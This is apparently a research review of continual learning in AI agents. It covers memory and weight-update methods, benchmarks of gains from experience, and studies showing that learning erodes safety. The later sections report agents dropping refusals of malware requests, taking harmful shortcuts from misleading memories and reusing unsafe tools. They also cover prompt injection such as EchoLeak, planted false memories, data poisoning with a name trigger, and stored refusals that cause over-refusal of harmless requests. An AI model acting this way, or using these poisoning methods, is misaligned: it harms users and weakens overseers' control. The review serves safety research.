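SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT described in 2025, has a model write its own training data. The model writes out a passage's implications, and an ordinary gradient update trains it on them. The system then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text, and reinforcement learning rewards the kind of writing that led to better answers. Accuracy reached 47%, compared with 33.5% when the model trained on the passage alone. But as the model trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. While it learns what to write, SEAL also needs questions with known answers, which are rarely available in everyday work.

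Test-time training updates some of a model's weights for the input at hand. For example, a model can train on a puzzle's worked examples before attempting the puzzle. This counts as continual learning only if the model keeps the changes afterward. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a related method for a world model, a network that predicts what will happen in a robot's surroundings. The world model adapts during planning when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

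Google's Titans design builds this kind of adaptation into the network. A small memory module changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to a series of parts that update at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones keep more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. This arrangement resembles the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually.

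IBM reports that Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard model and was good at finding details in long documents. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not show whether it could learn new skills in real use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu also warned that when several parts learn at once, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake.

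Cartridges, from Eyuboglu and colleagues (2025), let a model draw on a document without changing the model's weights. When a model reads a document, it stores temporary numbers called keys and values for every token, which later tokens can use. A cartridge is a much smaller set of such numbers. The system generates practice conversations about the document and uses gradient updates to adjust the cartridge until the model responds much as it would with the full text in its context. The scaffold can then load the cartridge whenever the document is relevant. In the researchers' tests, models performed as well with cartridges as with the full text, while using about 39 times less memory.

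If an agent made cartridges from its own past work, they would be lasting memory that it could switch on and off like skill files. But an overseer could not read them as text, so cartridges would lack one of the main advantages of notes.

### What the leading laboratories have deployed

There is no clear public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google continuously updates the weights of a flagship model from its everyday use, though a company could do this internally without announcing it. Publicly, they update their models by releasing new versions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), for example, list an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May that improved the style and quality of its answers. Google's cloud service lets businesses adapt Gemini with LoRA, but the customer chooses the data and decides when to do it.

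*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes the laboratories' main bet as of June 2026, which is to train models on huge numbers of checkable tasks in the hope of producing a general ability to work through mistakes and ambiguity. On this view, longer context windows may make weight updates from use unnecessary. According to the essay's subtitle, the laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data.

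Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI models increasingly help build their successors. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google intends to keep people overseeing the process. The models' help could shorten the time between releases, which would narrow the practical difference between a series of new models and a single model that keeps learning.

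A model may also be able to edit weights without a gradient. Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators reported on 2 November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fixed a known bug in a small language model by directly adjusting the small model's weights. That model's score on a mathematics test rose sixfold. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

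## Do today's agents get better with experience?

Agents usually do better when they keep their memory than when they lose it. But in the best tests so far, the gains are modest and come more often from a faster start than from better final work.

### Separating learning from ability

A high score after a month of work doesn't show that an agent has learned, because a strong model might have scored as well on the first day. A rising score isn't conclusive either, since the later tasks may have been easier. Researchers therefore run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once keeping its memory from task to task and once wiping it after each task. The difference is called the gain:

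gain = score with memory kept − score with memory wiped.

Suppose agent A scores 0.70 with its memory and 0.68 without it, while agent B scores 0.60 with its memory and 0.45 without it. A is the better agent, but B learned more, because its memory raised its score by 0.15, compared with 0.02 for A.

A also had less room to improve. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by dividing the gain by the difference between the highest possible score and the wiped score. If the highest possible score is 1, A achieved 0.02/0.32 of its possible improvement, or about 6%, and B achieved 0.15/0.55, or about 27%.

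For a short job, A is still the better choice. B would overtake it only if B's gain kept growing, so it matters whether gains compound over many tasks. The resources used for learning matter too. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) compares agents' improvement with the resources they used, and finds that the agent with the best final score is not necessarily the most efficient learner.

### Six jobs with something to discover

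Asawa and colleagues built six tasks, each a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. An agent can discover the structure as it works but could not have learned it in training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic and that experience should help. The last column of the table gives the share of available improvement that the best system overall achieved, calculated from the published totals.

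| Task | What the problems have in common | Improvement captured |
|---|---|---|
| 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer | Growth rates and price effects across three shops, only one of which is visible each year | 71% |
| 40 questions about a product database | What the cryptic table and column names mean, and which prices are in cents | 25% |
| 90 scans of a radio band | Which channels exist, including those silent at the moment | 24% |
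| 19 bug fixes in two software projects | Where the important code is and how to run the tests | 23% |
| 20 datasets on an invented disease | Which traits affect survival | 7% |
| 120 hands of poker | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% |

Two of the tasks reward efficiency. In the database task, a wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores 1, less 1/15 for each exploratory query. An agent that remembers which column marks verified purchases might need one query and score 0.93, while one that has to search for the column might need three and score 0.80. After the 20th question, a migration changes parts of the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes misleading.

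The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and memory, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The simplest memory kept the whole history in the context window. Others included a notepad that the model rewrote, the retrieval system Mem0 and the ACE playbook. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex kept one long conversation and compacted it as it grew.

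On average, the systems achieved between 6% and 25% of the available improvement. Sonnet 4.6 with its plain history came first, but almost half of its total came from sales forecasting, and it averaged about 16% on the other five tasks.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, which captured 9% with GPT-5.4, compared with 20% for the plain history, and cost more than three times as much. But Mem0 also captured 20% with the same model, so the results don't show that memory systems are worse in general. An agent also can't keep its plain history indefinitely, because a long enough job will fill any context window.

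### How experience made agents worse

In poker, five of the 12 systems won less with memory than without it. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but Sonnet 4.6's is not. It won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only about 115 when it kept a notepad.

Agents also overreacted to the latest result. One forecasting agent decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. Its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated the same product and predicted growth of about 16% a year. Its forecast for 2039 rose from 228 to 499 in a single round, although it had years of earlier evidence.

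The opposite mistake was not using old evidence at all. In the disease task, each dataset omits some of the traits that define the patient groups, so the agent has to estimate those groups from earlier studies. By the 15th dataset, one agent had seen the missing traits several times. It still decided that 28 of the 36 groups belonged to some other study, gave all 28 the same survival estimates, and scored barely above zero.

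To test how much learning carries over when the situation changes, Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after a switch, such as a new opponent or a migrated database, separately from the gain on the problems that followed. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with its plain history showed almost no gain on that first problem. They learned the current situation, then largely started again when it changed.

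*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that agents with retained experience repeated less of their earlier exploration but sometimes skipped checks that the new task required.

### Faster research, but seldom better results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on small AI research tasks. Each agent had 30 minutes per task to build either a program that made predictions from data or a formula that fitted the data. It could submit many solutions but had to choose a final one without seeing their scores on the hidden test data.

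The tasks came in nine families, each with three to five tasks. Three families used artificial data with a known common structure, one asked for formulas, three involved forecasting electricity use or traffic, and two used ordinary tables of data. An agent could not resubmit an old solution, because the target or the dataset changed with each task.

The main measure is the average, over the whole 30 minutes, of the best score reached so far, so it reflects both speed and quality. For example, an agent that reaches 0.8 after six minutes and never improves on it gets 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64. One that takes 15 minutes to reach the same score gets 0.40. The first agent leads by 24 points out of 100, even though both end with the same score.

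| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution, memory wiped → kept | Gain over the full 30 minutes | Gain when the clock starts at the first valid solution | Gain in the final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 → 9.5 | +21.3 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 → 7.7 | +20.9 | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 → 7.7 | +7.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5 → 6.1 | +6.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
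| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 → 8.4 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Every agent started faster with its memory, but the agents without memory mostly caught up. A quarter of the way through, the five agents with memory led by an average of 24 points, measured by best score so far. By the deadline, their average lead was 1.2 points.

Only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage once the researchers removed the benefit of starting sooner, and it also kept one when they compared equal numbers of valid solutions. It did so because its first solution was about seven points better with memory, while no other agent's improved by more than three. When the researchers also subtracted the score of the first solution, all five gains became negative. Experience gave the agents a better starting point, but there is no sign that it made them better at improving a solution.

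Sonnet 4.6 also had the most room to improve, since its final scores were the lowest of the five when the agents' memory was wiped. The two agents that scored highest without memory, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, ended with slightly lower scores when they had it. Similarly, among coding agents that rewrite themselves, those that were already good improved much less.

Most of Sonnet's average gain comes from two of the nine task families. Its final score rose by 41 points on the formula tasks and 18.5 on energy forecasting, but by only about one point on average across the other seven. Luck may explain part of the two large gains, because Qin and colleagues ran each comparison only once, except for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of the other four agents did worse on the formula tasks when they kept their memory.

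Another experiment tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Agents wrote summary cards about past tasks, and later agents received relevant cards, cards from an unrelated family of tasks, or no cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards improved the final result by similar amounts, so some of the benefit may come from general advice on running experiments. Very specific cards sometimes hurt performance, and in one case they kept Sonnet working on an inferior type of model.

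### Does the learning have to be in the weights?

None of the agents in these two studies changed its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares text-based and weight-based methods directly, using the small open model Qwen3-8B for most of its tests. It finds that the better method depends on what is changing.

When the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn, GEPA's rewritten prompts raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the method moved on to biology. Self-distillation, which trains the weights on new material while keeping the model close to its previous answers, was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. The comparison slightly understates how well learning stored as text can work, because GEPA carried a single prompt from subject to subject, whereas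 a real scaffold could save the finance prompt and load it again for finance questions.

The ranking changed when the model had to learn new facts from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. With GEPA, the model learned the changed facts best but got worse at answering questions about unchanged facts. Self-distillation did worse, roughly halving the score on unchanged facts. With GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, the model learned some of the new facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones.

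But GRPO did badly when the feedback was noisy. The task was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Training covered 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years to about 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GRPO and both text-based methods got worse at predicting later years. Text seems adequate for recording a definite fact or procedure, but much less so for learning a faint pattern from thousands of examples.

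Both kinds of learning helped with chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32% to 47%. Training the small model's weights on successful examples from a stronger agent raised its success from zero to 40%, but this isn't evidence that it could have learned as much from its own attempts. On ten-step chains, every version nearly always failed.

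Experience stored in a model's weights can be less durable than experience stored as text. *Route to Remember* (2026) tested how well a model could answer questions about past sessions. For recent material, the model scored 59.9% with memory in its weights and 51.9% when it read its stored memories as text. The score for memory in the weights fell to 32.4% as the material aged, and retrieved text was better for anything more than about twenty sessions old.

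### Three months of news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the length of a real job. Its agents went through the first three months of 2026 one simulated day at a time, reading the news and revising forecasts on 330 questions. As each question was settled, they saw the correct answer and could learn from their mistakes. One run with GPT-5.5, the best forecaster tested, took about 3,700 turns and filled the context window several times.

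Researchers tested three models with and without memory, and all three did better with it. GPT-5.5's forecasts also improved over the three months, and its top answer was eventually right for 25% of the questions. But much of that improvement came from new information rather than better forecasting skill, since its accuracy was only 18% when no new articles arrived.

GPT-5.5 also did better without a history of its own. Its accuracy was 31% when the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was known. In that setting it had only one question to work on at a time and no earlier forecast to stick to.

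To test how well agents recover from a bad start, Goel and colleagues gave five of them the weakest agent's initial forecasts. A confident correct forecast scored 1, no forecast scored 0, and a confident wrong one scored −1. The initial forecasts scored below zero, and the agents could see this as questions were settled. After three months, all five agents were still below zero, so they would have done better to withdraw every forecast. In the ordinary runs, some agents became overconfident because they treated explanations and lessons they had written earlier as established facts.

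### Does experience lift a ceiling?

The argument that learning makes agents dangerous depends partly on learning enabling them to do things they otherwise couldn't. These results support that claim for knowledge of a particular setting. An agent with no memory, however capable, cannot know about a silent radio channel or last year's sales at a shop whose records it can no longer see. When new tasks closely resemble old ones, such knowledge can remove most failures. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reports that agents solved 47 to 49 of 50 tasks with memory and 39 without.

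There is much less evidence that experience increases general ability. Given half an hour on the research tasks, the strongest agents reached about the same final quality without their memory as with it. Cursor's weight updates draw on far more experience than any of these tests, but they improved its measures of edits and user satisfaction by only 2% to 3%.

There is also no good evidence that gains compound. On the sales task, the best system's score had risen by the third forecast but then levelled off. Qin and colleagues report that, in their artificial data, experience helped every agent except Sonnet 4.6 more on later tasks than on the first. But an agent has no experience to use on the first task, so this mainly confirms that memory helps. If gains compounded, experience would help clearly more on the fifth task than on the second, and more on the hundredth than on the fifth.

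The tests are too short to settle whether agents get better with experience. Five 30-minute research tasks take two and a half hours, whereas an agent that did ten tasks every working day would complete about 1,250 in six months. Even *FutureSim* compresses its three months into a single run. Its agents' forecasts also don't affect the world, while an employee's decisions change their later work. A small gain per task could become large over 1,250 tasks, but an early mistake in the agent's notes could also spoil many later tasks.

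Newer models may also make better use of experience. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how much agents improved during two hours on a single task, and found that the improvement grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the later models' attempts beat their previous best, so the gain came not only from making more attempts. The result doesn't show that agents would retain what they learned after the task ended. But a scaffold can already save what an agent learns, and an agent that learns more from two hours of trial and error has more worth saving.

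## Does learning on the job weaken an agent's safety training?

An agent that saves what it learns can also pick up habits that make it easier to misuse. In most published experiments, agents that had learned from harmless work later refused fewer harmful requests or took more harmful shortcuts. But the size of the effect varies greatly between models, and some of the largest figures come from tests that probably exaggerate it.

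Shao and colleagues, who call harmful change of this kind "misevolution", ran the broadest set of experiments. They examined all four parts of the agent in their formula: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow.

### Models that trained on their own problems

In a training method called Absolute-Zero, a model generates coding problems, tries to solve them and is trained on the results by reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues took four models that the method's developers had trained this way and compared them with the same models before that training. One test, HarmBench, contains 400 harmful requests of many kinds. Another, RedCode-Gen, contains 160 requests for malicious programs, and the researchers ran it only on the two coding models.

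| Model | Safe responses on HarmBench, before → after | Refusals on RedCode-Gen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 64.8% → 57.0% | |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion weights | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion weights | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Safety fell modestly on HarmBench, but the coding models almost stopped refusing to write malware. The researchers inspected the problems and solutions from one of these training runs and found nothing harmful. They also repeated the training on two of the models, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

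At least two of the four are base models, which have had no post-training and so had little safety training to lose. SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, is a better test because it started from a post-trained model. After practising on increasingly difficult tasks, SEAgent completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of risky tasks, up from 39.5% before.

Part of that rise reflects skill. Practice had raised SEAgent's success rate in one code editor from 13% to 40.5%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more harmful ones. But the agent also became more willing to do harm. The original agent refused harmful instructions, whereas the trained one set to work when a user asked it to hide a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. On tasks involving phishing websites, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 18% to 71%. The rate fell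 in one of the ten categories. With only 140 tasks in all, the figures for single categories are rough.

### Agents that kept notes

One coding agent became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after learning on the job, even though its weights never changed. The agent, which ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds working on 50 ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies as it went. Shao and colleagues then gave it the 160 requests for malicious programs. It had refused 99.4% of them without its notes, but refused only 54.4% with them. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter of cases with notes it neither refused nor succeeded. Over the same period its success rate on the programming problems rose from 46% to 60%, so a company that tracked only performance would have seen the agent improve and missed the drop in refusals.

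The comparison is flawed because the agent's instructions also changed between the two tests. In the first, they said only that it was a helpful coding assistant. In the second, they also said that its memories came from successful tasks and could help it complete the current one. Some of the fall in refusals may be due to this encouragement rather than the notes themselves. A better comparison would have used the second test's instructions with irrelevant notes.

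Another experiment tested whether agents would follow a misleading record of success. The researchers wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new query. In one, a customer asks what the exchange policy is, and the agent's memory shows that refunds earn the highest satisfaction scores. The agent issues a refund the customer didn't ask for. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services, reasoning that the ratings probably came from less serious cases.

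Seven models chose a harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues say that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did so in more than 60% of cases, but in their own counts from one of the three runs, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It gave 39 unsafe answers out of 40, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 23 (57.5%) and GPT-5 gave 14 (35%).

Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge. This seems to have distorted the results little, since human experts disagreed with it on at most two cases per model. The comparison with agents that had no memory, which reportedly gave no unsafe answers, is more doubtful. The judge was told to assess whether the agent's memory had led it to an inappropriate decision. If it got the same question about an agent without a memory, it could hardly have answered yes. And because the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the 71.8% measures how readily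 models follow a misleading record, but not how often ordinary work produces one.

A smaller experiment did let the record build up by itself. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers asked it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

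This failure was sudden, while the decline under self-training was slow. A gradient update changes each weight only slightly, but a single new memory can enter the context window on the next job and immediately change the agent's decision. Regular tests would probably catch a slow decline early, but a test of the customer-service agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

### Tools and workflows

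Shao and colleagues tested tool-making with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save the program it wrote to do it. The second looked similar but contained a hazard, such as an archive that might overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Agents built on eight leading models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. In about half of these failures, the saved program was faulty. In the rest, the program was sound, but the agent left out a check that the new situation required.

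One agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later reused it on medical records. The records still contained ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this harm comes from reusing tools, because the researchers didn't test an agent that wrote a new program every time. Such an agent might make the same mistakes, but a mistake in a saved tool can recur in every later job that uses it.

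The researchers also hid malicious code in popular open-source projects to create 371 samples, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.3% of the time. The agents had learned nothing beforehand, so the test shows that they are bad at spotting hidden malicious code but doesn't show that learning made them worse. This weakness still matters for agents that learn, because they keep the tools they adopt.

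The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that rearranges an agent's steps to raise its score. Over 20 rounds on coding problems, AFlow produced a simple design in which the model makes three separate attempts and picks the best. Accuracy on the coding test rose from 82% to 93%, but refusals of requests for malicious programs fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

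Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, which was often the more harmful one. Simple arithmetic could explain much of the fall in refusals. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the system refuses only if all three attempts do. It will then refuse

0.363³ ≈ 0.048,

or about 4.8% of requests, close to the 5.6% observed. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows that a system can become much less safe even if the model is exactly as likely to refuse as before.

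### Why harmless experience could do this

The simplest explanation for the results with notes is that notes on successful work describe how to complete a task and hardly ever when to decline one. Another possibility is that the notes' length alone makes the model pay less attention to its safety instructions.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Continual Learning Exam*, tested both ideas in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They had agents built on seven fixed models collect experience from harmless tasks on the web and in a simulated household, then gave them harmful tasks. When the agents used a memory collected in advance, they carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks in all 21 combinations of model and test, by about 2 to 14 percentage points. In another version, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked.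 For five of the models, the researchers then replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the results on harmful web tasks.

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out without experience | With experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
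| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone made little difference, which suggests that the content of the experience caused most of the harm. The control isn't perfect, because a model may attend more to longer instructions than to the same amount of irrelevant text. But Zhao and colleagues also found that agents behaved less safely when the scaffold retrieved more entries, even though each entry was harmless. The agents showed no sign of recovering over more than 800 steps.

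The researchers also read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the experience had only taught the agent to format its actions correctly, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. These made up 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases on web tasks and 39% on household tasks. The agent had become more competent in these cases without becoming less cautious, so the overall figures somewhat overstate the loss of caution.

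Catastrophic forgetting could also explain the loss of safety when the weights change, since training only on coding problems doesn't penalize a model for losing its refusals. The training method matters too. Shao and colleagues took the correct solutions from one Absolute-Zero run and trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate them. Its rate of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, whereas reinforcement learning lowered it only to 63.5%, although the coding problems were equally harmless.

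Experience can also weaken trained habits unrelated to refusal. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for mathematics. The agent lost 0.7 points when it used the tool and 0.2 when it reasoned without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent therefore scored higher without the tool on easy problems that it could solve either way. On hard problems, using the tool raised the expected score if it increased the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points (the extra 0.5-point penalty divided by the 5-point reward).

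The researchers gave the agent a few easy problems and then tested it on hard ones, with its past results in the context window. With no past results, the version trained by reinforcement learning used the tool on 57% of hard problems and solved 59%. After five rounds of easy problems, it used the tool on 17% and solved 45%. The share solved by the original model, which lacked this training, fell only from 55% to 50%, so it ended up solving more hard problems than the trained version.

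This experiment measured accuracy, not safety, and it would count as continual learning only if the scaffold kept the history. Han and colleagues saw something similar in groups of eight agents that they had trained not to collude. When two or four colluders were enough to succeed, collusion increased from round to round. When success required six or eight, early failures discouraged further collusion. The agents moved towards whatever had worked, rather than towards bad behaviour as such.

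### Newer models and contrary results

In February 2026, Shao's laboratory repeated the 40 cases with 11 newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers, with or without the misleading memories. The other ten models gave unsafe answers in 10% to 20% of cases without the memories and in 62.5% to 80% with them. GPT-5.2 reached 62.5%, so it was no more resistant than GPT-5 had been in the earlier run.

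These results also undermine the earlier finding that agents without memory never gave unsafe answers. In the sales cases, the same ten models gave unsafe answers 40% to 80% of the time without memory, so memory explains only part of their behaviour there. The customer-service cases are more convincing evidence of memory's effect. Without memory, nine of the models gave no unsafe answers and the tenth gave one, but with memory all ten gave unsafe answers in 90% or 100% of cases.

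Experience can still affect Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite its perfect score. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, harmless experience made the model carry out more of the harmful tasks, both on the web and in the household. A model may recognise that a record is misleading and still be more inclined to act after reading many examples of successful work.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the tool tests, and their agents reused saved tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases. The rate before learning was necessarily zero, because the researchers counted only failures in which an agent reused a saved tool, and an agent that has not yet learned has none.

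The clearest contrary result comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Liu and colleagues let agents browse and post there for 48 hours and revise the file that sets out their own personality and rules. They then took one agent's revised file, gave it to agents built on four models, and exposed those agents to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks worked less often than before on all four:

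- MiniMax-M2.1: from 3% to 0%
- Qwen3-235B: from 37% to 33%
- DeepSeek-V3.2: from 23% to 13%
- Qwen3-32B: from 53% to 33%

There were 30 pages, so the two smallest changes are differences of one page each. The direction of the changes still makes sense, because about a third of Moltbook's most popular posts discussed security. The agents had therefore read a lot about being careful, and one of them wrote some of it down. Whether learning weakens safety may depend on what the agent learns from. Most paid work contains far more examples of finishing a job than of refusing one.

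None of these experiments includes a model released after January 2026. Newer models may be better at recognising a bad lesson, but also at applying one.

### How much safety the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of the problems they found. For self-training, they gave the model brief safety training on 1,000 pairs of example answers. For memory, they told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. For the workflow, they told the system to avoid unsafe answers when choosing among the three attempts.

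| Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses after self-training | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 72% |
| Refusals with coding notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Harmful shortcuts from stored experience | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Refusals after the workflow changed | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The safety training recovered the largest share of what had been lost, but it had the smallest loss to recover, and it needed extra data and computing. The reminder about memories had almost no downside. The coding agent solved 60% of its programming problems both with and without it.

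Reminding agents to check each project first helped more against hidden malicious code, raising the refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both still failed to refuse nearly a third of the malicious projects. The researchers also suggest scanning every new tool for faults and checking it again before each reuse, but they did not test this.

Reminders worked very unevenly in the 2026 repeat. Liu and colleagues report that a reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86% to 3%, but left Kimi K2's almost unchanged at 87%. In the memory cases, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers in sales from 100% to 0%, but the same model's rate in customer service stayed at 100%. Two models did worse in sales with the reminder. A company would therefore have to test such a reminder on each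 model and each type of work before relying on it.

Agents could also store examples of refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced harmful behaviour, even when the memory also contained examples of the agent complying with harmful requests. But the agents also began to refuse harmless requests. If stored refusals make an agent more likely to refuse, just as stored completed tasks make it more likely to act, the remedy changes how often the agent refuses without improving its judgement about which requests are harmful.

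### False memories planted through ordinary content

An attacker could also corrupt an agent deliberately, which nobody tried to do in most of these experiments. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw became public in 2025 and has since been patched.

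If an agent has no lasting memory, an attack like this stops working when the session ends. A learning agent might save the attacker's instruction as a lesson and follow it weeks later, when the email is no longer in the context window and nothing about the current job looks suspicious. An attacker could also plant false information, such as a new bank account for a supplier, which the agent would later treat as something it had learned for itself.

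Liu and colleagues' attacks in the Moltbook experiment included attempts to plant lasting instructions in an agent's memory. They report a single success rate for all their attacks combined, so it isn't clear how often these attempts succeeded. They also found that OpenClaw, the program that runs these agents, stores what it learns in six forms, including log files, skill files and changes to its own code, so a user would have to check all six after an attack.

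Researchers have begun to treat memory as a separate security problem. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists several tests and defences designed for agent memory, most of them from 2026.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An attacker who can influence training data could do harm that is harder to find and undo than the harm from a false note. One reason is that what a model learns in one area can affect its behaviour in others. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* describes experiments with 1,320 short texts, in which a model that learned a single new fact could apply it in unrelated contexts. The probability the model assigned to the key words before training predicted this effect. A LessWrong post, *what happens when you train models on false facts*, reports that training on false facts also blurs a model's internal distinction between true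 and false statements in general.

The most worrying case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. As Shao and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in areas unrelated to code.

Liu and colleagues tested how little bad data it takes to make a model dishonest. They trained four open models on ordinary data mixed with wrong medical answers, then measured how often the models made dishonest statements about other subjects. Dishonesty fell as the share of bad data shrank from 50% to 1%, but at 1% it was still roughly 30 percentage points above the original level for Qwen3-235B and 24 points above it for ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

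They also trained models on the answers that simulated users with strong biases preferred, and the models became less honest. This matters for companies that train models on user feedback, because some users can make a model less honest without attacking it, just by rewarding it for telling them what they want to hear.

### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

When a company trains on customers' interactions, the many honest ones may partly offset a few bad ones. In the medical experiment, more clean data meant less dishonesty. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can also have the opposite effect.

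In their main demonstration, which used a harmless trait, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German. Every list was a reply to a user with one particular first name. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added many ordinary lists written for other users. The model trained on this mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and to none of the others.

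The ordinary lists taught the model that the task of writing numbers had nothing to do with German, which left the name as the explanation. Similarly, suppose you fall ill after every dinner of mushrooms in cream sauce. You can't tell which ingredient is to blame, but you might suspect the cream because there is so much more of it. If you then eat many dinners of cream sauce without mushrooms and stay well, you will suspect the mushrooms. The task corresponds to the cream and the name to the mushrooms.

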